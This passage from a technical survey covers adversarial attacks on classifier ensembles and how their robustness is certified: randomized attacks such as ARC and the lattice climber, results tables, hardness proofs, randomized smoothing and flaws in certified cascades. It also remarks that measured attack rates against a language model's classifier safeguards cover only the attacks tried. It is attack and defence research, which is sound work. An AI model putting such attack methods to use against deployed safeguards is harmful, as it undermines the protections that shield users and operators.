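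If step 2 always finds the best perturbation, the attack's misclassification value comes within δ of the best possible after about 4·ln(m)/δ² rounds. For five members and δ = 0.1, that is 644 rounds. Thirty rounds guarantee only a value within 0.46 of the best, but the method converged much faster in the experiments.

For a few linear members, an exhaustive search can carry out step 2 exactly. With many members, that step is NP-hard, and for networks an exact search is impractical even with few. In those cases, Perdomo and Singer use gradient descent on the weighted sum of the reverse hinge losses. For networks, the loss depends on how far the true label's score exceeds the highest score of any wrong label, and they map it into the range from 0 to 1. Once a member misclassifies the input, its loss is zero and it no longer affects the gradient, which fixes one fault of the averaged attack.

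The other fault remains. In the two-member example, the hinge losses sum to 0.39 at (0.71, 0.71) and to 0.46 at (0.90, 0.44), where member 1 errs, so gradient descent settles on (0.71, 0.71) again. Both members have the same loss there, so their weights stay equal and every later round produces the same useless perturbation. Alternating between (1, 0) and (0, 1) would have given the attacker a value of 1/2.

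### The tests of 2019

Perdomo and Singer tested the method on linear classifiers, where they could compute exact answers, and on networks. The linear test used five classifiers for the digits 0, 1 and 2, each trained on a random quarter of the pixels. The ℓ2 budget of 1.3 lay between the smallest and largest distances from the images to the classifiers' boundaries. A budget above the largest distance does not always guarantee a joint perturbation, as the three classifiers in the plane show, although Perdomo and Singer state that it would.

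The network experiments used five downloaded ImageNet classifiers with different architectures and 100 photographs that all five classified correctly. The ℓ2 limit on the perturbation was 0.8. A perturbation of that size, spread evenly over an image's 150,528 colour values, changes each by about half a step on a scale of 255 steps. The table gives the accuracy of the most resistant classifier, averaged over the images.

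| Attack | Linear digit classifiers | ImageNet networks |
|---|---|---|
| Best attack on a single member | 100% | 99% |
| Attack on the averaged model | 55% | 55% |
| One round, exact search | 30% | not possible |
| One round, gradient descent | not given | 36% |
| 30 rounds, exact search | 16.8% | not possible |
| 30 rounds, gradient descent | 52% | 24.2% |

The one-round attack left at least one of the five networks correct on 36 of the 100 photographs, so a single perturbation fooled all five on the other 64. On those 36, an average of 2.25 networks were still correct. The attack on the averaged model fooled all five networks on 45 photographs, and the best single-model attack did so on only one.

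Because the attack is randomized, the 24.2% is not a share of photographs. If the networks were still fully fooled on the 64 photographs, the best network's accuracy on the other 36 averaged about 67%.

Part of the advantage over the averaged-model attack may come from extra computation. Perdomo and Singer ran 40 gradient steps per round, while the competing attack had a default of five, although they also tried nearby settings. In the linear experiments, the gradient version left the best member at 52%, while the exact method brought it down to 16.8%. No exact method was available for the ImageNet networks, so the best possible attack on them may have been much stronger than the one that left 24.2%.

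### ARC and an earlier randomized defence

Dbouk and Shanbhag's attack, ARC (short for "Attacking Randomized ensembles of Classifiers"), goes through the members in decreasing order of weight. For each linear member, it takes the current perturbation, adds a step towards that member's boundary, and rescales the sum to the full budget. The step is large enough that the result fools this member if any perturbation within the budget can. ARC keeps the result unless it raises the total weight of the members that classify the input correctly.

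In the two-member example, ARC starts with (1, 0), which fools member 1. The step for member 2 leads to (0.11, 0.99), which fools member 2 instead. Each perturbation fools one member, which is the best possible result.

Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that for two-label linear members that all classify the clean input correctly, ARC always fools at least one if any perturbation can, a property they call consistency. This guarantee is modest, because attacking each linear member separately and keeping the best result also achieves it. ARC can still miss a perturbation that fools several members. If the two thresholds are 0.7 instead of 0.9, the perturbation (0.7, 0.7) fools both members and has norm 0.99. ARC moves from (1, 0) to (0.39, 0.92), each of which fools only one member. Adaptive PGD does better, because its perturbation (0.71, 0.71) now fools both.

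For networks, ARC replaces each member with a linear approximation at the current point, takes a small step and repeats. It looks for the nearest boundary among all the wrong labels, or among a few if there are many. On CIFAR-100, checking only four labels made the attack more than 14 times as fast without weakening it. The approximation can be wrong away from the current point, so the guarantee for linear members does not hold for networks.

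The attack nevertheless changed the assessment of boosted adversarial training, a defence that Pinot and colleagues proposed in 2020. This defence trains one network on images perturbed to fool it and a second on images perturbed to fool the first, then picks one of the two at random for each prediction. In Dbouk and Shanbhag's tests with adaptive PGD, the defence did best when it picked the first network with a probability of about 0.9.

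On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, they measured these accuracies for ResNet-20 networks under an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255:

| Classifier | Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| First network alone | PGD | 45.66% |
| Randomized pair | adaptive PGD | 61.10% |
| Randomized pair | ARC | 40.71% |

The apparent gain of 15 percentage points became a loss of 5. The same reversal occurred for all five architectures tested and on four datasets, under both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ budgets.

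Simple arithmetic could have exposed the problem earlier. An attacker who targets only the first network makes it err on 54.34% of the images. The pair is right at most 10% of the time on those images, so its accuracy under this attack cannot exceed about 51%. The reported 61% was therefore too high because the attack used to measure it was too weak.

Adding a random start to adaptive PGD raised the measured accuracy to 62.80%, and ten random restarts raised it to 62.95%, as one would expect if the loss is highest at points that fool few members. When Dbouk and Shanbhag varied the probability of drawing each network and measured accuracy with ARC, the best choice was always to use only the first network.

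### Climbing one member at a time

The lattice climber attack of Gnecco Heredia and colleagues keeps a group of classifiers that its current perturbation fools. It tries to add each remaining classifier in turn by minimizing the sum of the reverse hinge losses over the enlarged group. If this finds a perturbation that fools the whole group, the new classifier stays. Otherwise, the attack drops it and returns to the previous perturbation. The attack is named after the semi-lattice that such groups form when ordered by inclusion.

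For two-label linear members, the final group is maximal, meaning no perturbation within the budget fools the whole group and another member. If a joint perturbation exists, the only maximal group is the whole ensemble, so the attack finds one. This guarantee requires an inner search that finds a perturbation whenever one exists, such as a linear or quadratic program.

The table shows how many members each attack fools in the two-member example, assuming that the inner minimization succeeds:

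| Threshold of both members | Adaptive PGD | ARC | Lattice climber | Most possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

A maximal group can be small. In the earlier example, where one central member conflicts with a hundred others, a climb that starts with the central member ends with only that member. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues start with the heaviest members, which is optimal for an ensemble of two. Since finding the heaviest group is NP-hard, no fast ordering rule can be optimal for every ensemble unless P = NP.

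The lattice climber's stronger guarantee requires more computation. Against m linear classifiers, ARC needs m gradient computations, while the lattice climber needs mT, where T is the number of steps in each inner search. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues suggest choosing T in proportion to m², which makes the total grow as m³.

With networks, a failed inner search no longer proves that the members resist a common perturbation, so the attack uses a looser rule. It picks a wrong target label for each member, keeps any new perturbation that fools members with a greater total weight than the old one did, and then recomputes the group. The final group may not be maximal.

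The looser version still did far better than earlier attacks on networks trained to have different weaknesses. The table gives accuracies on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. DVERGE and GAL are training methods meant to make an ensemble's members more diverse, which GAL does by making their gradients dissimilar.

| Ensemble | Adaptive PGD, ℓ∞ 8/255 | ARC, ℓ∞ 8/255 | Lattice climber, ℓ∞ 8/255 | Lattice climber, ℓ2 0.5 |
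|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 independent networks | 0.0% | 0.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 12 independent networks | 0.0% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| 3 DVERGE networks | 33.3% | 14.4% | 0.1% | 9.0% |
| 5 DVERGE networks | 31.3% | 26.3% | 0.6% | 17.2% |
| 8 DVERGE networks | 25.2% | 33.6% | 2.6% | 29.0% |
| 8 GAL networks | 4.2% | 19.0% | 0.1% | 6.4% |

These are the average accuracies of a member drawn at random. If three networks have equal weights, any image that at least one of them still classifies correctly has an average accuracy of at least 1/3. An accuracy of 0.1% therefore means that a single perturbation fooled all three DVERGE networks on more than 99% of the images. Likewise, the attack fooled all eight networks on at least 78%.

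### How number and diversity matter

Adding networks to an ensemble does not necessarily make joint perturbations rare. Twelve networks trained independently on clean images were as easy to fool together as three. The measured accuracy of DVERGE ensembles under ARC rises steadily with their size, from 14.4% to 33.6%, but results from the lattice climber show that most of this rise occurs because ARC becomes less effective as ensembles grow.

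Under the smaller ℓ2 budget, extra DVERGE networks did help, and a linear calculation suggests why. Suppose m linear members have weight vectors of length 1 at right angles to one another, and each boundary is at distance g from the input. The shortest perturbation that reaches every boundary is g(w₁ + … + w_m), which has length g√m. Nine such members therefore need a perturbation only three times as long as one member does. The required length grows more slowly with m if the weight vectors are more similar, and faster if they oppose one another.

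Gnecco Heredia and colleagues also attacked random linear classifiers in 256 dimensions, where independent random directions are nearly perpendicular. With boundaries about 0.2 from the input and a budget of 1, the lattice climber fooled every member of every ensemble they tried. The formula predicts that this budget is enough to fool up to about 25 members.

The same reasoning helps explain the difference between the two budgets on CIFAR-10. An image has 3,072 colour values, so an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows perturbations with an ℓ2 norm up to 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget of 0.5.

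A perturbation made for one network often fails to transfer, meaning it does not fool another. Low transfer is weak evidence that an ensemble resists joint attacks, although it is sometimes taken as evidence that the networks have different vulnerabilities. Dbouk and Shanbhag found that each of three DVERGE networks kept about 87% accuracy against perturbations made for the others, but that an attack aimed at all three together succeeded on nearly every image. The 2026 results of Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues on a pool of 20 digit classifiers support the same conclusion.

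In *Do Deep Minds Think Alike?*, Khan, Yi and colleagues (2020) showed that an attacker can choose which of several networks a single perturbation fools. They trained digit classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights, then tested four of them on 25 images of the digit zero. For every image and each of the 15 non-empty groups of these networks, they found a perturbation that made the whole group answer "nine" while the others still answered "zero". All 16 patterns of right and wrong answers therefore occurred near every image, counting the clean image as the pattern without errors.

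The researchers were surprised that fooling more of the four networks took smaller perturbations on average, and they suggest that their algorithms were far from optimal. But their attacks also had to keep the remaining networks correct, and there were fewer of these when an attack fooled more networks. When networks are trained on the same data, fooling them all may well be easier than fooling some and keeping the others correct. In a related test, a perturbation that fooled many of the networks was also more likely to affect a fifth network that the attack had not used.

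The other experiment used pre-trained ImageNet networks. In *Adversarial Robustness of Model Sets*, Megyeri, Hegedűs and Jelasity prescribe a wrong label for each network and approximate each network by a linear function at the current point. Under this approximation, a perturbation produces the prescribed labels if it satisfies a system of linear inequalities. One version of their attack takes a step for the network furthest from its prescribed label, another combines the steps for all networks, and a third solves the inequalities as equations. All three recompute the approximations after each step.

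In one case, an imperceptible change to a photograph of a lizard led six networks to give six different labels: bison, balloon, pole, acorn, washbasin and custard apple. The attack also succeeded when the target for all networks was the least plausible label, and when the target labels required steps in directions as different as possible. Sets of networks with different architectures were somewhat more robust than sets with similar architectures but different sizes, though the perturbations that fooled them were still too small to see.

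### Worst-case hardness and trained networks

These successes are consistent with the hardness proofs, because trained networks need not resemble the instances in a reduction. In the four-label construction from 3-SAT, the attacker must find a compatible combination of wrong labels, and perhaps only one of the 2^n sign patterns provides it. Six ImageNet networks with 1,000 labels allow about 10¹⁸ combinations of wrong labels, but Megyeri and colleagues could reach combinations chosen at random. An attacker does not have to search for a compatible combination when almost all of them are reachable.

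Having many input coordinates helps the attacker. If the weight vectors of m two-label linear members are linearly independent, the equations w_i·v = g_i always have a solution, so a joint perturbation exists for a large enough budget. A few networks on an image with 150,528 coordinates give far fewer equations than unknowns, at least in the linear approximation, so the budget is the only obstacle. No perturbation of any size fools all three classifiers in the plane, but this is possible only because their weight vectors are linearly dependent.

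NP-hardness therefore does not assure the owner of a trained ensemble that a joint perturbation will be hard to find. A failed attack also does not show that no joint perturbation exists. The attack may have failed only because it used a poor loss function, as happened with boosted adversarial training. Even on the tiny networks of Amir and colleagues, gradient attacks missed almost half of the known joint errors.

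The same caution applies to defences outside image classification. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++ (January 2026) uses ensembles of classifiers to protect a language model against misuse, and the evidence for it is a measured rate of successful attacks. That rate covers only the attacks that testers tried, and a stronger attack can raise it.

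## What can be certified about an ensemble

A joint perturbation is a short, easily checked proof that the ensemble can fail. A defender who wants to rule one out needs a certificate that covers every perturbation within the budget, and there are complexity-theoretic limits on how short such certificates can be.

### Short proofs of failure, long proofs of safety

For ReLU networks, deciding whether a joint perturbation exists is NP-complete, so deciding that none exists is coNP-complete. If every ensemble without a joint perturbation had a short certificate that a fast program could check, this second problem would be in NP, and NP would equal coNP. Most complexity theorists expect that they differ.

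NP ≠ coNP implies P ≠ NP, which rules out a verifier that is fast, sound and complete on every instance. NP ≠ coNP also has the stronger consequence that some robust ensembles have no short certificate of robustness. A complete verifier's branch-and-bound tree is a certificate of robustness. The tree for the two one-neuron members had only five linear programs, but for some ensembles it must grow faster than any polynomial, whichever ReLU the solver splits first.

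Certification remains hard even with a generous safety margin. Suppose a fast, sound verifier could certify every ensemble in which at least 12% of the members stay correct under each perturbation. Running it on ensembles of linear classifiers with four labels would then distinguish Håstad's two kinds of formula, which is NP-hard.

Verifiers can still be fast and sound if they are allowed to answer "don't know". Some classes of ensembles are also easy to verify in every case. For example, if the members are linear classifiers with two labels and no joint perturbation exists, there is always a list of weights λ₁, …, λ_m that serves as a short certificate of this.

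### Certifying members one at a time

The ensemble certificates that take the least computation reuse certificates for single members. A member is certified if it gives the true label at x and a sound verifier has proved that no perturbation within the budget changes its output.

| Claim about the ensemble at x | Sufficient condition |
|---|---|
| No joint perturbation exists | one member is certified |
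| No perturbation fools members of total weight β | certified members weigh more than 1 − β |
| The majority vote stays correct | more than half of the members are certified |
| Every randomized attack has value 0 | one member is certified |

These conditions are sufficient but far from necessary, because fooling two members together can take a much larger perturbation than fooling either one. For example, if two members are linear binary classifiers with unit weight vectors at an angle θ and boundaries at the same ℓ2 distance g from the input, the shortest perturbation that fools both has length g/cos(θ/2) and lies halfway between the weight vectors.

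| Angle θ | Distance to fool either member | Distance to fool both |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | g | g |
| 90° | g | 1.41g |
| 120° | g | 2g |
| 170° | g | 11.5g |
| 180° | g | impossible |

In every row, certifying each member separately proves the pair safe only up to distance g. At 170°, this is less than a tenth of the distance over which the pair is actually safe.

In *Certifying Joint Adversarial Robustness for Model Ensembles*, Jonas and Evans (2020) tested robustness certificates on handwritten digits. In their ensemble of ten, they trained each network to resist perturbations of only one digit. The network for threes had certificates for 84.2% of the threes but only 8.5% of all test images.

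The ensemble uses a unanimity rule, which returns a label only if all members agree and otherwise rejects the input. It errs only when every member gives the *same* wrong label, so one certified member is enough to prevent an error. The table gives the share of test images with a certificate at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1.

| Networks | Unanimity rule | Average of scores | Clean images the unanimity rule rejects |
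|---|---|---|---|
| 1, trained on all digits | 72.7% | 72.7% | none |
| 2 | 77.3% | 78.1% | 6.0% |
| 5 | 84.1% | 85.3% | 8.1% |
| 10 | 85.4% | 85.6% | 9.7% |

The ten networks together have ten times as many parameters as the single one, so some of the gain may come from the extra parameters rather than from combining specialists. When Jonas and Evans applied the same approach to a majority vote of five specialists, they could certify almost no images, because usually only one of the five was robust on any given digit. Specialists suit the joint question because one robust member is enough, but a majority vote needs several members that are robust on the same image.

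### Certifying the average

Alternatively, one can treat the averaged scores as the output of a single network and certify that network. Averaging is linear, so Jonas and Evans could add it as a final layer and run an existing verifier unchanged. For the two linear members at angle θ, this closes the whole gap. Their averaged weight vector has length cos(θ/2), so the average's boundary is at distance g/cos(θ/2), which is also the size of the smallest joint perturbation.

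Theorem 4.1 of the same paper states that if the average is robust, so is the unanimity ensemble. The theorem is correct because if every member scored the same wrong label above the true one, the average would too. But the printed proof includes the false claim that at least one member must be robust on its own. The pair at 120° is a counterexample. At each perturbed input, some member must score the true label higher, but it can be a different member each time.

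The theorem does not exclude joint perturbations when members can err in different ways. If we start with the eight linear members built from all the clauses on a, b and c, and drop the one for (not a or not b or not c), the perturbation (1, 1, 1) fools all seven remaining members. Yet under the average each wrong label scores 1/7, compared with 1/2 for the true label, and no perturbation with an ℓ∞ norm below 3.5 changes the average's answer. A certificate for the average would therefore be valid, but it would not show whether one perturbation can fool every member.

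Jonas and Evans also describe averaging as the less strict of the two tests. It gave slightly higher figures in their experiments, but neither test certifies every input that the other does. If one member always favours the true label by 1 and the other can favour a wrong label by 10, the average can be wrong, but the unanimity rule cannot be fooled because the first member is always right. A defender who uses the unanimity rule can run both tests and certify an input if either succeeds.

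For networks with two labels, linear bounds give a certificate aimed directly at joint perturbations. Suppose a verifier has shown that member i's error margin, the wrong label's score minus the true label's, satisfies

e_i(v) ≤ a_i·v + c_i

for every v within the budget. The averaging certificate for two-label linear members then applies to these bounds: if some weighted average of the right-hand sides stays below 0 throughout the budget, no joint perturbation exists.

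The two one-neuron members show what this gains. They err when max(0, v₁ + v₂) and max(0, v₁ − v₂), respectively, reach 1. Under an ℓ∞ budget ε, the input to each ReLU lies between −2ε and 2ε, and the standard upper bound on max(0, t) over that range is t/2 + ε. The margins are therefore at most (v₁ + v₂)/2 + ε − 1 and (v₁ − v₂)/2 + ε − 1. Each bound is guaranteed to be negative only for ε below 0.5. Averaging the bounds cancels v₂ and leaves v₁/2 + ε − 1, which is at most 1.5ε − 1 and so stays negative for ε up to about 0.67. The smallest budget that allows a joint perturbation is ε = 1, so averaging closes a third of the gap between 0.5 and 1 without any branching.

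*Enhancing Certifiable Robustness via a Deep Model Ensemble* (2019) uses the same cancellation to build more robust ensembles. Fragile networks tend to have linear bounds with steep slopes, and a suitable weighted average of the networks can partly cancel these slopes. Equal weights do not guarantee this when there are few networks to choose from, so the paper's method, RobBoost, optimises the weights. It first normalises the margins, because scaling up a network's scores enlarges its margin without making it more robust.

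Lipschitz bounds are simpler but ignore the directions in which the members' leads fall. If a member's lead for the true label is g at the input and falls by at most K per unit of distance, the member is safe within a radius of g/K. The average of two members has a lead of (g₁ + g₂)/2 and a slope of at most (K₁ + K₂)/2, so it is safe within (g₁ + g₂)/(K₁ + K₂). With leads of 1 and 3 and constants of 2 and 4, the members' radii are 0.5 and 0.75, and the average's is 4/6, or about 0.67. The average's radius always lies between the members' radii, so a verifier that uses only their separate Lipschitz constants can never show that the average is more robust than its best member. To show that, the verifier has to bound the slope of the average itself.

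### Randomized smoothing

Bound-propagating verifiers struggle with large networks. Randomized smoothing avoids looking inside the network by changing the classifier. The smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate of the input and returns the label that the base classifier gives most often. A theorem by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter says that its answer cannot change within the ℓ2 radius

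R = (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where p_A is a lower bound on the probability of the most frequent label, p_B is an upper bound on that of any other label, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. In practice p_B is set to 1 − p_A, which simplifies the radius to σ·Φ⁻¹(p_A).

For the linear pair at 120°, with g = 0.5 and σ = 0.5, noise leaves a single member's answer unchanged with probability 0.841, so the radius is σΦ⁻¹(0.841) = 0.5. For the average, the probability is 0.977 and the radius is 1. Both radii are exact because smoothing a two-label linear classifier does not change its answers.

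Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers*, explain the gain through variance. Noise on the input makes a network's lead for the top label fluctuate. If k similar networks fluctuate with correlation ζ, averaging their scores multiplies the variance by

(1 + ζ(k − 1))/k.

This factor approaches ζ as k grows, so the benefit levels off unless the networks are uncorrelated. Suppose the fluctuations are Gaussian, ζ is 0.5, and averaging leaves the mean lead unchanged. Ten networks then reduce the variance to 55% of a single network's, which increases the radius by about 35%. Adding more networks cannot bring the total increase above about 41%.

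In experiments on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, ensembles of 3 to 10 networks raised the average certified radius by 5% to 21% over their strongest member. Training the same architecture from different random seeds was enough to get this gain. The highest average radii were 0.86 on CIFAR-10 and 1.11 on ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 figure is about half the ℓ2 radius needed to cover an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

In *On the Certified Robustness for Ensemble Models and Beyond*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2021) found that standard ensembles bring only marginal gains in certified robustness. They prove that, under a smoothness assumption, diverse gradients and large confidence margins are necessary and sufficient for a certifiably robust ensemble, and they train the members for these properties. Their finding of marginal gains is compatible with the more favourable result above if a gain of 5% counts as marginal. The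 variance formula also predicts small gains for networks that react similarly to noise.

*Multi-head Ensemble of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness* (2022) replaces separate networks with one network that has several output heads, which reduces the computation needed for training and certification. *Promoting Robustness of Randomized Smoothing* (2023) averages networks trained by different methods and derives the averaging weights from theory instead of fitting them to the training set.

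The amount of computation matters because p_A has to be estimated by sampling. If all of 1,000 noisy copies get the same label, the lower bound on p_A at 99.9% confidence is 0.993, which limits the radius to 1.23 at σ = 0.5. With 100,000 copies the limit is 1.9. An ensemble multiplies the computation by its number of members. Horváth and colleagues avoid much of this extra computation by running a few members first and the full ensemble only when those few disagree, and by sampling in stages when the required radius is known in advance. Staged sampling cut the number of samples by a factor of up to 55.

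A smoothing certificate applies to the smoothed classifier and holds only with the chosen confidence. When the members are networks rather than two-label linear classifiers, a perturbation may still fool the original average, or even all the original members at once. A defender can instead smooth each member separately. A certificate for any one smoothed member then rules out a perturbation that fools all the smoothed members.

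### Why cascades of certified models fail

A cascade runs its members in a fixed order and returns the answer of the first one whose verifier succeeds at the input. If none succeeds, it returns the last member's answer. Earlier work counted the cascade as certified whenever at least one member was. *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* (Mangal, Wang and colleagues, 2022) proves that this rule is unsound even if every member's own verifier is sound.

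A one-dimensional example shows the flaw. The input is 0, its true label is "seven", and the budget is 1.

- Member 1 answers "seven" below −0.5 and "one" above. At 0 it is wrong, but it is only 0.5 from its boundary, so its verifier does not succeed.
- Member 2 answers "seven" everywhere below 5, so its verifier succeeds at 0.

The cascade returns "seven" and reports the answer as certified. At 0.6, member 1 is 1.1 from its boundary, so its verifier succeeds and the cascade returns "one". Member 2's certificate guarantees that member 2's answer stays the same, but not that the cascade keeps using member 2. Member 2 is correct everywhere within the budget, so no joint perturbation exists there, but the cascade still errs.

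Mangal and colleagues turned this into an attack on published cascades. The attack searches for a point where a member with a different answer gets a certificate and no earlier member does. That member must already disagree with the cascade at the clean input, unless it is the last member, which answers by default when every verifier fails.

| Data and budget | Best single member, certified | Cascade, claimed | Cascade, accuracy under attack |
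|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, ℓ∞ 0.1 | 95.54% | 96.33% | 11.17% |
| Digits, ℓ∞ 0.3 | 56.21% | 65.41% | 7.67% |
| Digits, ℓ2 1.58 | 43.96% | 74.50% | 35.81% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 2/255 | 52.65% | 64.87% | 58.15% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 36/255 | 50.26% | 58.72% | 57.17% |

All the claimed figures are too high, though by different amounts. Mangal and colleagues write that the cascade's accuracy under attack is almost always below the certified accuracy of its best member, but their results show this in 7 of 15 configurations, all on digits. In the other eight, including every one on CIFAR-10, the cascade's accuracy under attack was higher than its best member's certified accuracy. A stronger attack might change this, because accuracy under attack is only an upper limit on true robustness.

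They also give a sound replacement, a weighted vote that keeps track of certificates. Let V be the weight of the members certified for the winning label, U the weight of all members without a certificate, and W_j the weight of the members certified for another label j. The vote is certified if V > U + W_j for every j, which means the winner still leads even if every uncertified member switches to the strongest rival. The rule can succeed without an absolute majority. For example, if seven members each have weight 1, with three certified for the true label and two for each of two wrong labels, the vote is certified because 3 > 0 + 2.

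In one thought experiment, three members are each correct and certified on half of 100 inputs, arranged so that exactly two of them are certified on each of the first 75. The vote is then certified on 75% of the inputs. Three such members can do no better, because they supply 150 certificates in total and the vote needs two for each input. If no two members were certified on the same input, the vote would be certified on none. Initial tests on real data showed that the right balance of overlap and difference is hard to achieve.

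### Why robust training is harder than attacking

A defender can also try to choose the network's parameters to make it robust. Marro and Lombardi prove that this is harder in the worst case than attacking a finished ReLU network. Attacking is NP-complete, while finding parameters that make the network robust on even a single input is Σ₂ᵖ-complete.

A problem is in Σ₂ᵖ if the answer is yes exactly when there is a short y such that, for every short z, a fast check of y and z succeeds. Here y is the parameter set and z is the perturbed input. Equivalently, Σ₂ᵖ contains the problems an NP computation could solve if it had instant answers to NP problems. Unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, a defender who could solve every attack problem instantly would still have no polynomial-time method for finding robust parameters.

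The proof uses formulas with two groups of variables. The network's parameters, each 0 or 1, encode the first group, and its inputs encode the second, with values above 1/2 meaning "true". Except at the clean input, the network gives the wrong label exactly when the formula is true. A robust parameter set is therefore a choice for the first group that makes the formula false for every choice of the second. With one parameter p and one input a, the formula "p and a" has the robust setting p = 0. The formula "(p or a) and (not p or a)" has none, because it is true whenever a is true.

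The problem must restrict the defender to permitted parameter values, because otherwise the defender could set every weight to zero and get a constant classifier, which is robust but useless. The problem as printed joins the two conditions with "implies", so a forbidden parameter set counts as a solution. The correct connective is "and", which the proof uses.

Choosing parameters for several ReLU networks so that no joint perturbation exists is also Σ₂ᵖ-complete, under Marro and Lombardi's assumption that all inputs and parameters have short descriptions. This follows because the problem has the same "there exists … for every …" form as the single-network problem and includes it as a special case.

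Marro and Lombardi suggest that this asymmetry may be one reason why attackers keep breaking new defences. This explanation is plausible but incomplete. The theorem concerns the hardest training problems, and a defender can choose an architecture that is easy to certify, such as a large-spread tree ensemble. A simpler problem with many of the broken defences is that their designers had tested them with weak attacks.

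A second result reverses the asymmetry by moving the defence to prediction time. Counter-Attack runs an exact attack on every incoming input and flags the input if a perturbation within ε changes its label. If an attacker moves x to a point x′ within ε that the classifier labels differently, Counter-Attack flags x′ because moving back to x changes the label. An attacker with a larger budget must find a wrongly labelled point whose entire ε-ball has the same wrong label. Deciding whether such a point exists is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, while running the defence is only NP-hard.

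Each prediction requires an NP-hard computation, and flagged inputs must be passed to a fallback, for which Marro and Lombardi suggest a slower, more robust model or a person. This arrangement is safe as long as the classifier is right on the clean input. If the classifier is wrong there but the input is flagged, the person corrects the error. An attacker may then be able to move the input to a nearby point where the same wrong answer is no longer flagged, which is the same flaw the cascade has.

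Using a heuristic attack makes the check computationally feasible but gives up the guarantee. Marro and Lombardi's pool of attacks found distances that increased almost linearly with the true distances, with an average R² above 0.99. A defender who corrects for the usual overestimate could still be vulnerable to an attacker who searches for inputs where the overestimate is larger.

### Measuring diversity

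Certificates for averages improve when the members' weaknesses differ, so a designer would like to measure that difference directly. In *On the Diversity of Adversarial Ensemble Learning*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025) define diversity at an input as the average of the members' worst-case squared errors minus the worst-case squared error of their average, with each worst case taken separately over perturbations within the budget. They prove that computing this diversity exactly is NP-hard, even for two ReLU networks.

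Their proof reduces 3-SAT to this calculation. A shorter argument uses Sälzer and Lange's one-layer network, whose largest output y is n/2 for a satisfiable formula and at most n/2 − 1 otherwise. Let

g = max(0, y − n/2 + 1),

which can reach 1 in the first case and is always 0 in the second. Take g and −g as the two members, with a target value of 0. Their average is 0 everywhere, so the diversity is 1 if the formula is satisfiable and 0 if it is not. Even deciding whether the diversity is zero is therefore NP-hard. The difficulty comes from finding one network's worst case, and the second member only cancels the first.

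Guo and colleagues instead approximate each network by a linear function around the input. A member with output f(x), target y and gradient ∇f then has the worst-case squared error

(|f(x) − y| + ε‖∇f‖)²,

where the gradient's norm is the dual of the budget's. Expanding the square for every member and for the average splits the diversity into three computable parts:

- prediction diversity, the spread of the members' outputs on the clean input, which does not depend on ε;
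- gradient diversity, the amount by which the members' mean squared gradient norm exceeds that of the average, multiplied by ε²;
- cross diversity, which combines errors with gradients and grows in proportion to ε.

Earlier methods mostly used the angles between the members' gradients, but these angles don't determine the ensemble's worst-case error, even when combined with the members' average error. In two two-dimensional examples, the cosine between the two gradients is −0.45 and the members' average worst-case error is 24, but the ensemble's worst-case error is 8 in one and about 7.2 in the other. Similarly, as Guo and colleagues increased the number of networks in an ensemble to 12 on CIFAR-10 images, the ensemble's loss under attack kept falling, although the average cosine and the members' average loss hardly changed.

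The AdvEOAP training method pushes the members towards different predictions on perturbed images, which increases both gradient diversity and cross diversity. The decomposition is exact for linear members. For networks, it can guide training but cannot certify the ensemble, because the linear approximation may fail anywhere away from the input.
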